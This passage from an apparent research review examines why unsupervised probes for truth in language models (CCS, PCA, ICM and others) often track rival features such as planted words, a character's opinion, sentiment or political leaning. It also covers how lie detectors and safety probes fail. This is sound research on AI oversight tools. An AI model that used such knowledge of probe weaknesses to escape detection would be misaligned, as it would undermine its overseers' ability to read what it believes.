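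This account predicts trouble when several features reverse, and the bottom rows of the table seem to fit that prediction. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the same procedure's accuracy at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the seed, as the two-feature model would lead one to expect. Roger, by contrast, found that ten seeds gave similar directions, but on datasets chosen because a supervised probe did well on them.

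The eigenvalues help explain the difference. On Amazon reviews, the first is clearly larger than the rest, so the pairs isolate a single contrast. On SNLI, the eigenvalues decline gradually. Across the nine datasets, Schouten and Bloem found this flatter pattern where CCS was unreliable. Nine datasets on one model is limited evidence, but anyone can compute the eigenvalues without labels and check them before trusting a probe.

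They examined one failure in detail, on COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects. Each question asks which of two choices is more plausible. In one item, a host served dinner to his guests, and the possible effects are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The median CCS probe at the answer word was right 55% of the time.

To find out what the first eigenvector tracked, Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores. In these, the unpleasant option scored high and the pleasant one low. An option describing hungry guests scored 3.2, and one describing gracious guests scored −2.3. For a man who cut into a long line, confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him −2.9. When neither option was clearly worse, as with a car that either accelerated or had its door open, both scores were close to zero.

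The strongest contrast in these pairs therefore seems to be sentiment. Schouten and Bloem did not score the direction against sentiment labels, so the evidence is a reading of selected examples, but the pattern is easy to see in the ones they print. Nobody added this contrast deliberately. People who write a plausible and an implausible ending to a story often make one nastier, so sentiment reverses between the two copies just as truth does.

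The second eigenvector predicted the correct choice 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS seeds, which reached 68%. PCA's second component was also more accurate than its first, at 71% against 54%. On RTE, another dataset about implication, the first component was 49% accurate and the second 68%, so something similar may be happening there. On both datasets, the model's activations contained a usable signal for the right answer, but it ranked below a stronger contrast. The eigenvalues alone don't reveal that the second direction tracks the right answer. Schouten and Bloem recognised it by comparing its predictions with the labels.

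## What does a probe find when a rival feature is planted?

The sentiment contrast in COPA occurred naturally, so Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to work out what their first eigenvector tracked. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a rival feature to the text. They knew its value for every question, so they could score each probe against both the right answers and the planted feature.

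They used three older language models. Chinchilla-70B, published in March 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues had already tested T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it with further training on instructions. Each experiment compares a default prompt with a modified one. For both prompts, they ran CCS, PCA and k-means with 50 seeds each, alongside random probes and logistic regression. They published the accuracies as plots, so most of the results can be read as patterns but not as exact figures.

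### "Banana" or "Shed"

In the first experiment, the default prompt gives a film review, then "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and the label word. The modified prompt adds a full stop and one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed".

With the default prompt, all three unsupervised methods accurately classified the sentiment of the reviews given to Chinchilla. With the random words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means accurately predicted the random word instead. The 50 CCS probes split into two groups, and one group, a substantial share of the total, predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

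In the two-feature model, a run that misses the rival finds truth. In this experiment, CCS classified sentiment no better than chance, so the probes that missed the random word apparently did not find sentiment either, and what they tracked is unknown. The activations still contained sentiment. In a plot of their top three principal components, the reviews group mainly by random word and, less clearly, by sentiment.

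The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because Farquhar and colleagues took activations at the last token, which is the label word in the default prompt but the random word in the modified one. The change therefore planted a rival and also moved the point at which they read the activations. Moving that point can make a probe less accurate even without a rival, as it did for Schouten and Bloem's PCA at the full stop and for CCS after Roger's "That's right!" Adding the same word to every review would separate the two effects. The high accuracy on the random word still shows that the probes had found the rival, though reading the activations at that word must have helped make it salient.

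### Alice states her opinion

Real datasets rarely contain a feature as crude as a random last word. The second experiment introduces a character, Alice, as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the modified prompt includes Alice's opinion of it, randomly set to positive or negative. The question "What do you think?" follows, and the prompt ends with "I think it is" and the label word. The label word is the last token in both prompts, so the probe reads from the same position.

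On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS probes no longer split by seed. The plot of principal components shows two main groups, one for each opinion, and each divides further by sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem at every layer they tried.

Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that they do not know whether these probes read off the beliefs of a simulated character. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" once in the sentence about Alice and once at the end. The two words are the same when the label agrees with her opinion and different when it disagrees. A probe that detects only whether the words match would therefore give the same answers as a probe for what Alice thinks.

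Another possible explanation is that the probe tracks how predictable the last word is. According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so a reader would expect the label word that matches her opinion to come next. Any of these explanations would count against the claim that CCS finds truth, but only the first supports the further argument that future methods will confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of characters it simulates.

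### Alice dislikes companies

The third experiment uses DBpedia, a dataset of short texts that fall under fourteen topics, such as company, animal and film. Each prompt offers two topics for a test text, one of them correct. Alice gives no opinion on the test text, but three worked examples before it show her choosing between topics. In the default prompt she is right every time. In the modified prompt she is right about an album but wrong about two companies because, according to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". Each prompt ends with her choice for the test text, "Choice 1" or "Choice 2".

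Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that tracks Alice's answers is wrong on that half and right on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored the two halves separately. They used only the texts on other topics to decide which of the probe's two outputs to count as "true", because otherwise the outputs of a probe that tracked Alice could have been swapped and scored as right on the company texts.

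On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on the company texts, though they differed from the others only in their starting weights. CCS did well on the other topics, so testing it only on albums, animals and films would not have revealed the problem. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer even on companies.

This result fits the two-feature model well. Half of the texts are about companies, so the right answer and Alice's answer agree half the time, as the model requires. PCA picks the stronger feature, so truth must have been stronger here, but CCS can still end on a slightly weaker rival from many starting points. If exactly 45% of the seeds had ended on Alice's answers, the model would imply that this feature was about 85% as strong as truth.

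Word matching cannot explain these probes, because the prompt contains no earlier answer to the test item. It is less clear that the probes made a mistake, because the completed text states that Alice says "Choice 1", not that the topic is choice 1. The prompt has already announced that she will not say "Company". A probe for whether the statement about Alice is true would therefore give her answers on company texts, which count as wrong in this experiment.

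### Three prompts with nothing planted

The fourth experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which people often repeat common misconceptions. Each text contains a question and an answer, followed by a question about whether the answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues compared three versions of this prompt. The default has no introduction. The "literal" version begins with instructions to interpret each question literally, research the answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" version begins with a statement that a Professor Smith was given the same instructions. The wording came from the creators of TruthfulQA, so nobody had designed it to make CCS fail.

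On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The literal prompt does not mention a professor, so the improvement does not depend on invoking a character.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that these differences are irrelevant and that a method that detected knowledge would not be sensitive to them. That seems too strong. The instruction to avoid myths describes the standard TruthfulQA uses to judge answers. Burns and colleagues also claimed only that CCS works when the model actually evaluates whether the input is true, and the longer prompts may encourage it to do so. Still, without labels nobody would have known that the default prompt was the worst of the three. In an online post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that choosing a plain default prompt offers no protection.

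In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If two methods have accuracies a and c and make independent errors, they agree on a share ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) of the questions, which is 68% when both are 80% accurate.

Differences in difficulty between questions can be enough to raise agreement above this level. Suppose both methods always answer half of the questions correctly and are 60% accurate on the other half, with independent errors. Each is 80% accurate overall, but they agree on 76% of the questions. So extra agreement does not prove that two methods track the same direction. In the experiment with the company texts, many CCS probes gave answers that PCA did not, which shows that the two methods can differ. The methods' accuracies are better evidence against the consistency term. On Chinchilla, k-means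 did about as well as CCS, often with a higher average, and always varied much less between seeds.

### When the planted feature loses

The results are clearest for Chinchilla, but they often differ for the other models and datasets. The table shows which feature the unsupervised methods mostly tracked after the prompt change.

| Planted feature | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
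| Random word, film reviews | The word; CCS splits by seed | The word, less accurately | More often the right answer; CCS splits by seed |
| Random word, DBpedia | PCA and k-means: the right answer; CCS: either one | Neither, near chance | More often the right answer; CCS splits by seed |
| Alice's stated opinion | Her opinion | Her opinion | Her opinion, if repeated; CCS more split |
| Alice's dislike of companies | PCA and k-means: the right answer; almost half of CCS: Alice's | Whether the text is about a company | The right answer |

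The seed matters mainly for CCS. On DBpedia with random words, CCS probes trained on the same Chinchilla activations found the right answer with some seeds and the random word with others. When the planted feature was Alice's stated opinion, this split disappeared on Chinchilla, as one would expect if the opinion were a much stronger feature than truth.

Farquhar and colleagues varied how often the prompt repeated Alice's opinion, from not at all to seven times. On Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention was enough for the probes to pick up her opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the same pattern only after several mentions, with added sentences such as "It's clearly positive". The researchers also tried several wordings of the default prompt at once, as Burns and colleagues had done, and saw no major effect.

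The most prominent feature can vary with the dataset, even when the language model and the random words stay the same. On film reviews, the random word was the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations. On DBpedia, the first principal component separated texts by whether choice 1 was correct, and the random word appeared only along the second, so PCA and k-means found the right answer despite the added words. BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, followed roughly the same pattern as the film reviews, although the methods were not very accurate on it even with the default prompt.

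T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL differ mainly in the second model's instruction tuning, so they make a fairly clean comparison. The tuning seems to have made the right answer more salient relative to the planted features. Farquhar and colleagues point out that T5-FLAN-XXL's activations also formed groups by whether the text was about a company, and they call it luck that the right answer was the more prominent feature. With only one instruction-tuned model, it is hard to say whether this was luck or a regular effect of the tuning.

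The unsupervised methods failed in a different way on T5-11B. On DBpedia with random words, they were near chance, but logistic regression solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the right answer was linearly readable but not salient enough to find without labels. This may be correct, but they measured logistic regression on its training data, where a probe can score well by memorising. In the company experiment, CCS on T5-11B reached only about 60% on the other topics with either prompt and did much better on companies, so it had probably learned to recognise companies and little else.

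### A search for political beliefs

In all of these experiments, the prompt spells out the rival feature or describes it at length. Farquhar and colleagues also looked for other people's beliefs without planting them. They assembled propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs and tried to show that CCS had found the beliefs of people who hold that stance, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate.

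Their post gives several possible reasons. The hypothesis may be wrong, Chinchilla may have been too weak to pick up the regularities, or their code may have had a bug. They thought CCS had probably found no robust direction. They were certain that the probes had generalised poorly from the training texts to the texts used to interpret them, which may explain the whole result. They still thought the hypothesis was probably correct, but they were less confident than before.

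Publishing this failure was useful because it limits what we can conclude from the successful experiments. They show that a sufficiently prominent rival can displace the right answer, but not that the beliefs of political groups or famous people are prominent enough to do so in ordinary text. COPA is still the better example of an unplanted rival, and the rival there was sentiment rather than anyone's beliefs.

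### Probes that fail under negation

A researcher can also separate truth from its rivals by changing the statements so that they no longer agree. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) did this with negation in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers.

Levinstein and Herrmann first trained supervised probes using Azaria and Mitchell's method. These probes are small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and they learn from labelled statements on topics such as animals, cities, inventions and scientific facts. On a topic left out of training, they were 69% to 97% accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also trained new probes on all the affirmative statements plus the negated statements about either facts or companies, and tested them on the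 negated statements about the other topic.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, new probes | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so chance accuracy was about 50%, and five of the six original probes scored below that. Levinstein and Herrmann list features that would match truth on the original statements, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that tracked the first feature would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. An accuracy of 37% means the probe tends to reverse its answers when "not" appears. The model of Bürger and colleagues predicts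 this reversal for a probe that relies mostly on the XOR of truth and polarity.

The new probes improved only modestly, even though they had seen the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann take this as further evidence that the original probes had not found truth. But for the test on facts, the training data contained only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so the negated statements made up 3% of the data and had little influence on the loss. Bürger and colleagues got better results from training on both kinds of statement.

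### Low loss and no truth

Levinstein and Herrmann then ran CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. A shorter online version of the paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, reports that linear probes reached a loss between 0.002 and 0.004, which is close to perfect, but an accuracy of only 53% to 56%, where the lowest possible score is 50%. These probes are a practical example of what the theorems allow. If the losses refer to the training pairs, memorisation may be part of the explanation, since memorising 550 pairs needs only 1,098 coordinates and LLaMA 30b's activations have several times that many. However, CCS did much better on pairs of this kind in experiments by Bürger and colleagues.

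Non-linear probes with one hidden layer did no better, with accuracies from 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, they had clearly learned to detect the word "not". Their average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones.

The normalisation should have removed that difference. The preprint called the step ineffective, but the 2024 journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, restricts the criticism to non-linear probes and credits Daniel Filan with pointing out that linear ones could not separate the two groups. For example, suppose the affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negated ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate, and no line separates them, but a non-linear probe can still tell them apart by multiplying the two coordinates.

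Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that coherence cannot isolate truth in principle. For any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, equals one. The equation is correct, but it doesn't apply directly to CCS, which compares x with its negation. If the probe tracks "true and commonly believed" and x is an obscure truth, neither x nor its negation has the property, so the probe outputs 0 for both and the consistency term is 1. Their other example, "believed by most people", satisfies the consistency condition whenever most people believe exactly one of the two statements. So the argument works for only some of the rivals they list.

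Readers of the online version objected that Levinstein and Herrmann had used activations only from layers 52, 56 and 60, because they expected a model to evaluate truth late in its computation. One reader said that middle layers handle abstract features better. Another reported that the best probe on an 80-layer Llama model was at layer 22, and recommended averaging a probe's scores over all tokens because single scores are noisy. Layer choice and noise could account for some of the low accuracies, but they do not explain why probes that worked on affirmative statements from the same layers reversed their answers on negated ones. The paper's overall conclusion has also held up so far, since *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

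### Does a base model have knowledge of its own?

A reader of the post about Chinchilla raised the more basic objection that a base model (one trained only to predict text) has no knowledge of its own for a probe to find. In the reader's view, the model learns to simulate the people who wrote the text, so every candidate a probe finds is the view of some simulated speaker. The nearest thing to knowledge would be roughly an average of human opinion, which the model computes around its middle layers and then adjusts to fit the speaker. Only later training, which encourages one consistent character, could give a model something like its own view.

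Another reader replied that a concept of reality helps a model predict text even if nobody in the text knows the facts. Suppose some children expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has eaten them. A good model predicts that the children will find none. It is simpler for a model to represent one reality and treat beliefs, lies and fiction as departures from it than to learn a separate reality for each speaker. The first reader accepted that "averaged" was the wrong word, but doubted that a model would store facts and widely shared beliefs in recognisably different ways.

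If the objection is right, Chinchilla was an odd choice for these experiments. One of the researchers replied that they used it for technical and organisational reasons. They had planned to apply CCS to models trained with reinforcement learning, to see whether coherent beliefs develop as a model becomes more like an agent, but ran into the problems with CCS first. He agreed that the lack of such models was a significant limitation, but still expected that they would also represent the knowledge of simulated characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many probes fail on newer models when the model adopts a persona with false beliefs, which gives his expectation some support.

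The objection does not affect the film review results much. Whether or not Chinchilla has beliefs, its activations contained the sentiment of each review, and the probes found something else.

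## Do newer methods or a few labels avoid the problem?

Planted words and opinions can mislead CCS because their XOR with the label word remains after mean subtraction. One remedy is to remove that XOR before training. Other remedies require a probe's answers to meet constraints beyond consistency under negation, or use a few labels.

### Subtracting the means within clusters

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues change only the normalisation. They average the two activations in each contrast pair and group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that infers the number of clusters from the data. Within each cluster, they normalise the φ⁺ and the φ⁻ separately, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then run CCS or PCA on the result as usual.

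The film reviews show why this can work. Their activations had five parts:

φ = w·u₁ + s·u₂ + k·u₃ + ws·u₄ + wk·u₅

The label word w changes sign between the copies, so the average of a pair is s·u₂ + k·u₃. If the k term is stronger than the s term, the clusters will separate the "Shed" reviews from the "Banana" reviews. In the "Shed" cluster k is always 1, so wk equals w, and subtracting the means removes both. That leaves s·u₂ + ws·u₄. Only the second term reverses between the copies, so a probe with low loss has to track sentiment.

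But the average also contains the tone of the review, s. If the tone is stronger than the appended word, the clusters will separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. Among the favourable ones s is always 1, so ws equals w. The subtraction then erases the feature the probe was meant to find and leaves the appended word. Laurito and colleagues assume that a pair's average contains no information about knowledge, and say this seems to hold in practice. For film reviews it can't hold exactly, because both copies contain the review and its tone determines the right answer. The same is true of any question that the model has answered internally before it reaches the label word. The method actually needs the rival feature to form clear clusters and the answer not to.

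The clustering also leaves one rival in place, as the paper acknowledges. If the model has a direction for the three-way product wsk, this feature equals ws in one cluster and −ws in the other. Its mean is therefore zero in both, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove it. A probe along that direction would get every "Shed" review right and every "Banana" review wrong.

The table gives mean accuracies on film reviews for layer 24 of Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023.

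| Planted feature | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Clustering improves the probes a lot against random words, though they remain well short of the supervised ceiling. It gives PCA almost no improvement against Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found smaller gains for the opinion than for the words in five other models. On Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, clustering made the probes less accurate when the prompt contained an opinion. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, and saw no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

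Laurito and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Alice avoids the word "Company", and got a different result from the one on Chinchilla. Even with ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes gave the right topic for company texts and none adopted Alice's answers. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B is too small for her bias to be salient. But the model often followed her bias when simply prompted for an answer, and its accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% once the examples showed that bias. Most probes therefore gave the right topic even though the model's output was often wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped CCS would do.

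Clustering did not change the effect of prompt wording. On CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, PCA was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% with the longer "literal" and "professor" prompts, whichever normalisation it followed. Logistic regression, used as a ceiling, reached 81% with all three prompts, so the right answer was about equally readable each time. The longer prompts probably just made it more salient, though Laurito and colleagues take the difference in PCA's accuracy as a sign that the knowledge itself changes with the prompt.

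### The same answer in other words

VINC, a method from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, builds on PCA over the differences within contrast pairs. It also requires invariance, meaning that a probe should give the same answer when a question is reworded. This requirement rules out features that depend on the wording, but not truth.

Which rival probes the invariance term penalises depends on what the paraphrases vary. Suppose each film review comes in five versions, each with its own random "Shed" or "Banana". A probe that detects the word would give different answers across versions of the same review, and the invariance term would penalise it. If all five versions of a review keep the same word, the probe is perfectly invariant. Alice's opinion and the unpleasantness of an ending in COPA also stay the same under any rewording that still reports them. Researchers can exclude a rival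 this way only if they have already thought of it and vary the feature it detects.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave up probes altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a language model finds easy to predict from one another. It then uses those labels as training data or as examples in a prompt. For questions xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score of a set of labels is

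α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after reading the other examples, and α is a constant, usually 50. The first part is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up. On its own it would reward giving every question the same label. The second part discourages this with simple rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be true.

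No one can check every possible set of labels, so the search builds one up:

1. It gives random labels to eight examples.
2. It picks another example and assigns the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

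Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K (school maths problems) and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. The Alpaca task is to say which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Labels from ICM | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
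| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM comes within about a point of the dataset's labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where those labels are the correct answers. It does better than the labels on Alpaca, where they are the judgements of single annotators. It also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Wen and colleagues estimate human accuracy on that task at 60%, so human labels would have held the model back.

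ICM's large lead over CCS does not show that mutual prediction is a better criterion than consistency under negation, because ICM's labels were used for fine-tuning, whereas CCS fitted a single direction to a frozen model. Part of the benefit also doesn't depend on finding the right labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt full of randomly labelled examples closes 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the examples must help mainly by showing the model the form of the task.

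The content of ICM's labels matters somewhat. Wen and colleagues corrupted correct labels at random until they were as accurate as ICM's, and prompts with the corrupted labels did worse than prompts with ICM's. ICM's mistakes therefore seem to follow a pattern that the model shares. The consistency rules were secondary, much as the consistency term is in CCS. Removing them made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every example the same label.

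Mutual predictability seems unlikely to solve the problem that many features are logically consistent, though Wen and colleagues present it as an answer. Suppose each maths problem mentions which solution a professor prefers, and the labels always agree with the professor. These labels never contradict one another. After a hundred examples the model would see the pattern and might predict each further label with probability 0.99. For the correct labels, which require solving the problem, it might manage 0.9. Over 1,000 examples, the log probabilities sum to about −10 for the professor's labels and −105 for the correct ones, so the professor's labels score higher. These probabilities are invented, but labels that can be read directly from the text will generally be easier to predict than answers that take work.

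The ICM paper also tests for a different failure, using pairs of poems in which exactly one mentions the sun. That poem was labeled the better one, but the model was told only to judge which poem is better, with no hint about the sun. The task was designed to be impossible, and ICM did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. But the intended labels were free of contradictions, and a model that noticed the pattern could have predicted each one from the rest. If so, the search missed a high-scoring solution because the model's ordinary idea of a good poem led it elsewhere. This failure would matter more if the concept that wasn't salient were truth.

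### Political leaning, toxicity and a professor's word

Canavan and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on datasets where another feature competes with the intended one. They used Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning and took activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems.

In the first set of tests, the task was to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers picked one solution at random and marked it by adding a line in which a professor gives the same answer, scattering extra exclamation marks and question marks through it, or rewriting it in the past or future tense. The other two datasets needed no such marking. LIAR contains political statements rated for accuracy by fact-checkers, with a separate label for political leaning that is uncorrelated with accuracy. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels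 for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar traits.

| Wanted feature | Rival feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | A professor's agreement | Most methods lose over 10 points |
| Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| Correct solution | Tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Factual correctness | Political leaning | All but ensembles of PCA probes track the rival more |
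| Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All but one prompting method track the rival about as much or more |

Punctuation and tense lowered accuracy only a little, although they were as consistent and as easy to describe as the professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues suggest that these features are less salient to the model, which fits the earlier evidence about variance. However, they inferred salience from the drop in accuracy and did not measure it separately.

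The professor's agreement is also a less clear-cut rival than the others. The prompt reads "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by a number. Outside an experiment, a professor's answer to a school maths problem is good evidence. The model reads one problem at a time, and no single problem reveals that the researchers chose the number by tossing a coin. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the right answer. The same could be true of Alice's opinion, because the earlier prompts introduced her as an expert.

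That excuse doesn't apply to LIAR. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the same statement was factually correct, CCS, PCA, prompting and even probes trained with labels on an easier task agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. The wording of the question determines which XOR with the label word counts as truth, but it apparently had little effect on which XOR was strongest in the activations. An eight-billion-parameter model may also lack information about whether many of these statements are accurate, which would leave little truth for any method to find. It must have had some, since the ensembles of PCA probes did better.

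On Civil Comments the exception was bootstrapped prompting, which has the model label the examples, puts those labels into the next round's prompts, and repeats. Canavan and colleagues used it instead of ICM because it takes less compute and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate. Its labels did not follow toxicity on Civil Comments, but they did follow political leaning on LIAR. The PCA ensembles followed toxicity but not political leaning. With only one success each, neither method looks dependable, and someone without labels could not have told which of the two to believe.

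Rival features also occurred naturally in a dataset of shell commands, where the task is to tell malicious sequences from safe ones. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter online account, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results there partly to features such as length. They also report that training sets with few or no examples of one answer often made the results worse, and that the methods were about as confident on political opinions with no correct answer as on maths.

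### What an easy task can teach

Easy-to-hard training fits a probe on questions that people can label reliably, in the hope that it also works on questions they can't. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on statements that one number is larger than another. On the shell commands, this probe reached an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one) of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, even though the two tasks have little in common. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67. They tested political leaning and toxicity only on the 8B model, so it is unknown whether a larger model would also help there.

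The two-feature model may explain how a probe that has learned only about numbers can end up tracking politics. Suppose the direction learned from the easy task leans towards the rival, at an angle α from the truth direction on the hard task. On a hard question, the truth term is then a·cos α and the rival term is b·sin α. If the rival is three times as strong as truth (b = 3a), it decides every conflict case once tan α exceeds 1/3, or α exceeds about 18 degrees. The labels on the easy task can't correct this lean, because the rival is absent there and the lean causes no errors.

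Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on both tasks at once, minimising a weighted sum of the supervised loss on the easy questions and the CCS loss on the hard ones. The labels are meant to rule out directions unrelated to truth, while CCS adapts the probe to the hard questions. In the two-feature model, this helps only if the labels push the truth term above the rival term, because the CCS loss strengthens whichever is larger. On LIAR and Civil Comments, the hybrid probe followed the rival feature, as the other probes did.

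Truth may be among the strongest few features even when it is not the strongest, as in COPA. Ensembles are based on this possibility. Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or principal components. They weighted the probes' scores in two ways.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, reversing any whose answers differ from those of the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples. This keeps the probes from cancelling out, but if most of them track political leaning, the consensus will too.

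The other scheme scores each probe on the labelled easy task and gives it a weight proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). Suppose one component out of 256 has an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task and the rest are at chance. It gets about 55 times the weight of any other component, but only 18% of the total weight. The components also differ in scale, so the strong ones still contribute more than their weights suggest. Rescaling all the probes to equal variance removes this difference, but accuracy fell when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with a professor. Although strong directions may mislead, rescaling amplifies the weak ones, and most of those are probably noise.

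### How many labels would it take?

Methods described as unsupervised already use labels to decide which end of a probe's direction means "true". They also use labels to choose the layer if the researcher picks the one with the highest accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varied strongly from layer to layer, so this choice can matter a good deal.

A few labels on the hard task itself would help more. With 256 principal components, each usable in either direction, there are 512 candidates. A candidate unrelated to the right answer has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching 15 labels by luck. If one candidate is always right, the chance that any unrelated one also matches all 15 labels is below 2%. Fifteen labels would therefore have been enough to reject the random word in the film reviews, provided that truth was among the candidates.

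Rivals that usually agree with truth are harder to reject. One that gives the right answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of matching the labels on 15 random examples, and it takes about 90 labels to reduce that chance to 1%. A rival such as the human simulator can agree with truth on every example that people are able to label, and then no number of labels will be enough to reject it.

A large number of labels also doesn't help if they leave out cases where the candidate features differ. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes training data for a probe that should detect sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a false claim. Each pair of examples has one where the user's claim is true and one where it is false, and the assistant agrees in the same words in both. The identical replies prevent a probe from relying on what the assistant writes. But since the assistant always agrees,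 a reply is labeled sycophantic exactly when the user's claim is false. A probe that detects only falsehood therefore fits all the labels, however many pairs there are. To separate sycophancy from falsehood, the data would need to include replies that correct the user.

### Labels, negation and layers

Negation shows how much the mix of labelled examples matters. Bürger and colleagues describe a general truth direction and a second direction that reverses when a statement contains "not". Suppose both have strength 1 and the activations have independent noise with variance 1 along each. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to the labels by least squares on a large sample, with true and false statements equally common. The calculation is not from their paper.

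| Negated statements in the training set | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 50% |
| 3% | 92% | 55% |
| 20% | 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 84% | 84% |

With 3%, the probe has seen correct labels for negated statements but still does little better than chance on them. The same may have happened to Levinstein and Herrmann's retrained probes, although those were not linear. The correct labels were too few to outweigh the accuracy that the second direction adds on affirmative statements.

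The probe that tracks truth most faithfully has the lowest accuracy on affirmative statements (first column), because it doesn't use a direction that helps on those statements. Anyone who compared these probes on affirmative statements alone would reject it.

Labels also can't help a probe find truth at a layer where the model hasn't yet computed it. The word "not" is visible in the text, so a model can register it early, but to work out whether "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true, the model has to recall where Oslo is and combine that with the negation. At a layer where the model has only registered "not", a probe trained on labels can still beat chance if the labels are unbalanced. For example, if 60% of the negated statements are true and 60% of the affirmative ones are false, a probe that detects only "not" is right 60% of the time. If half the statements of each kind are true, a probe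 at that layer falls to chance.

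## How can one test which feature a probe has found?

Balancing the test set exposes a probe that detects only the word "not". It also exposes probes that detect other rival features, if a researcher can label those features or write them into the text.

### A balanced test

A researcher could proceed as follows:

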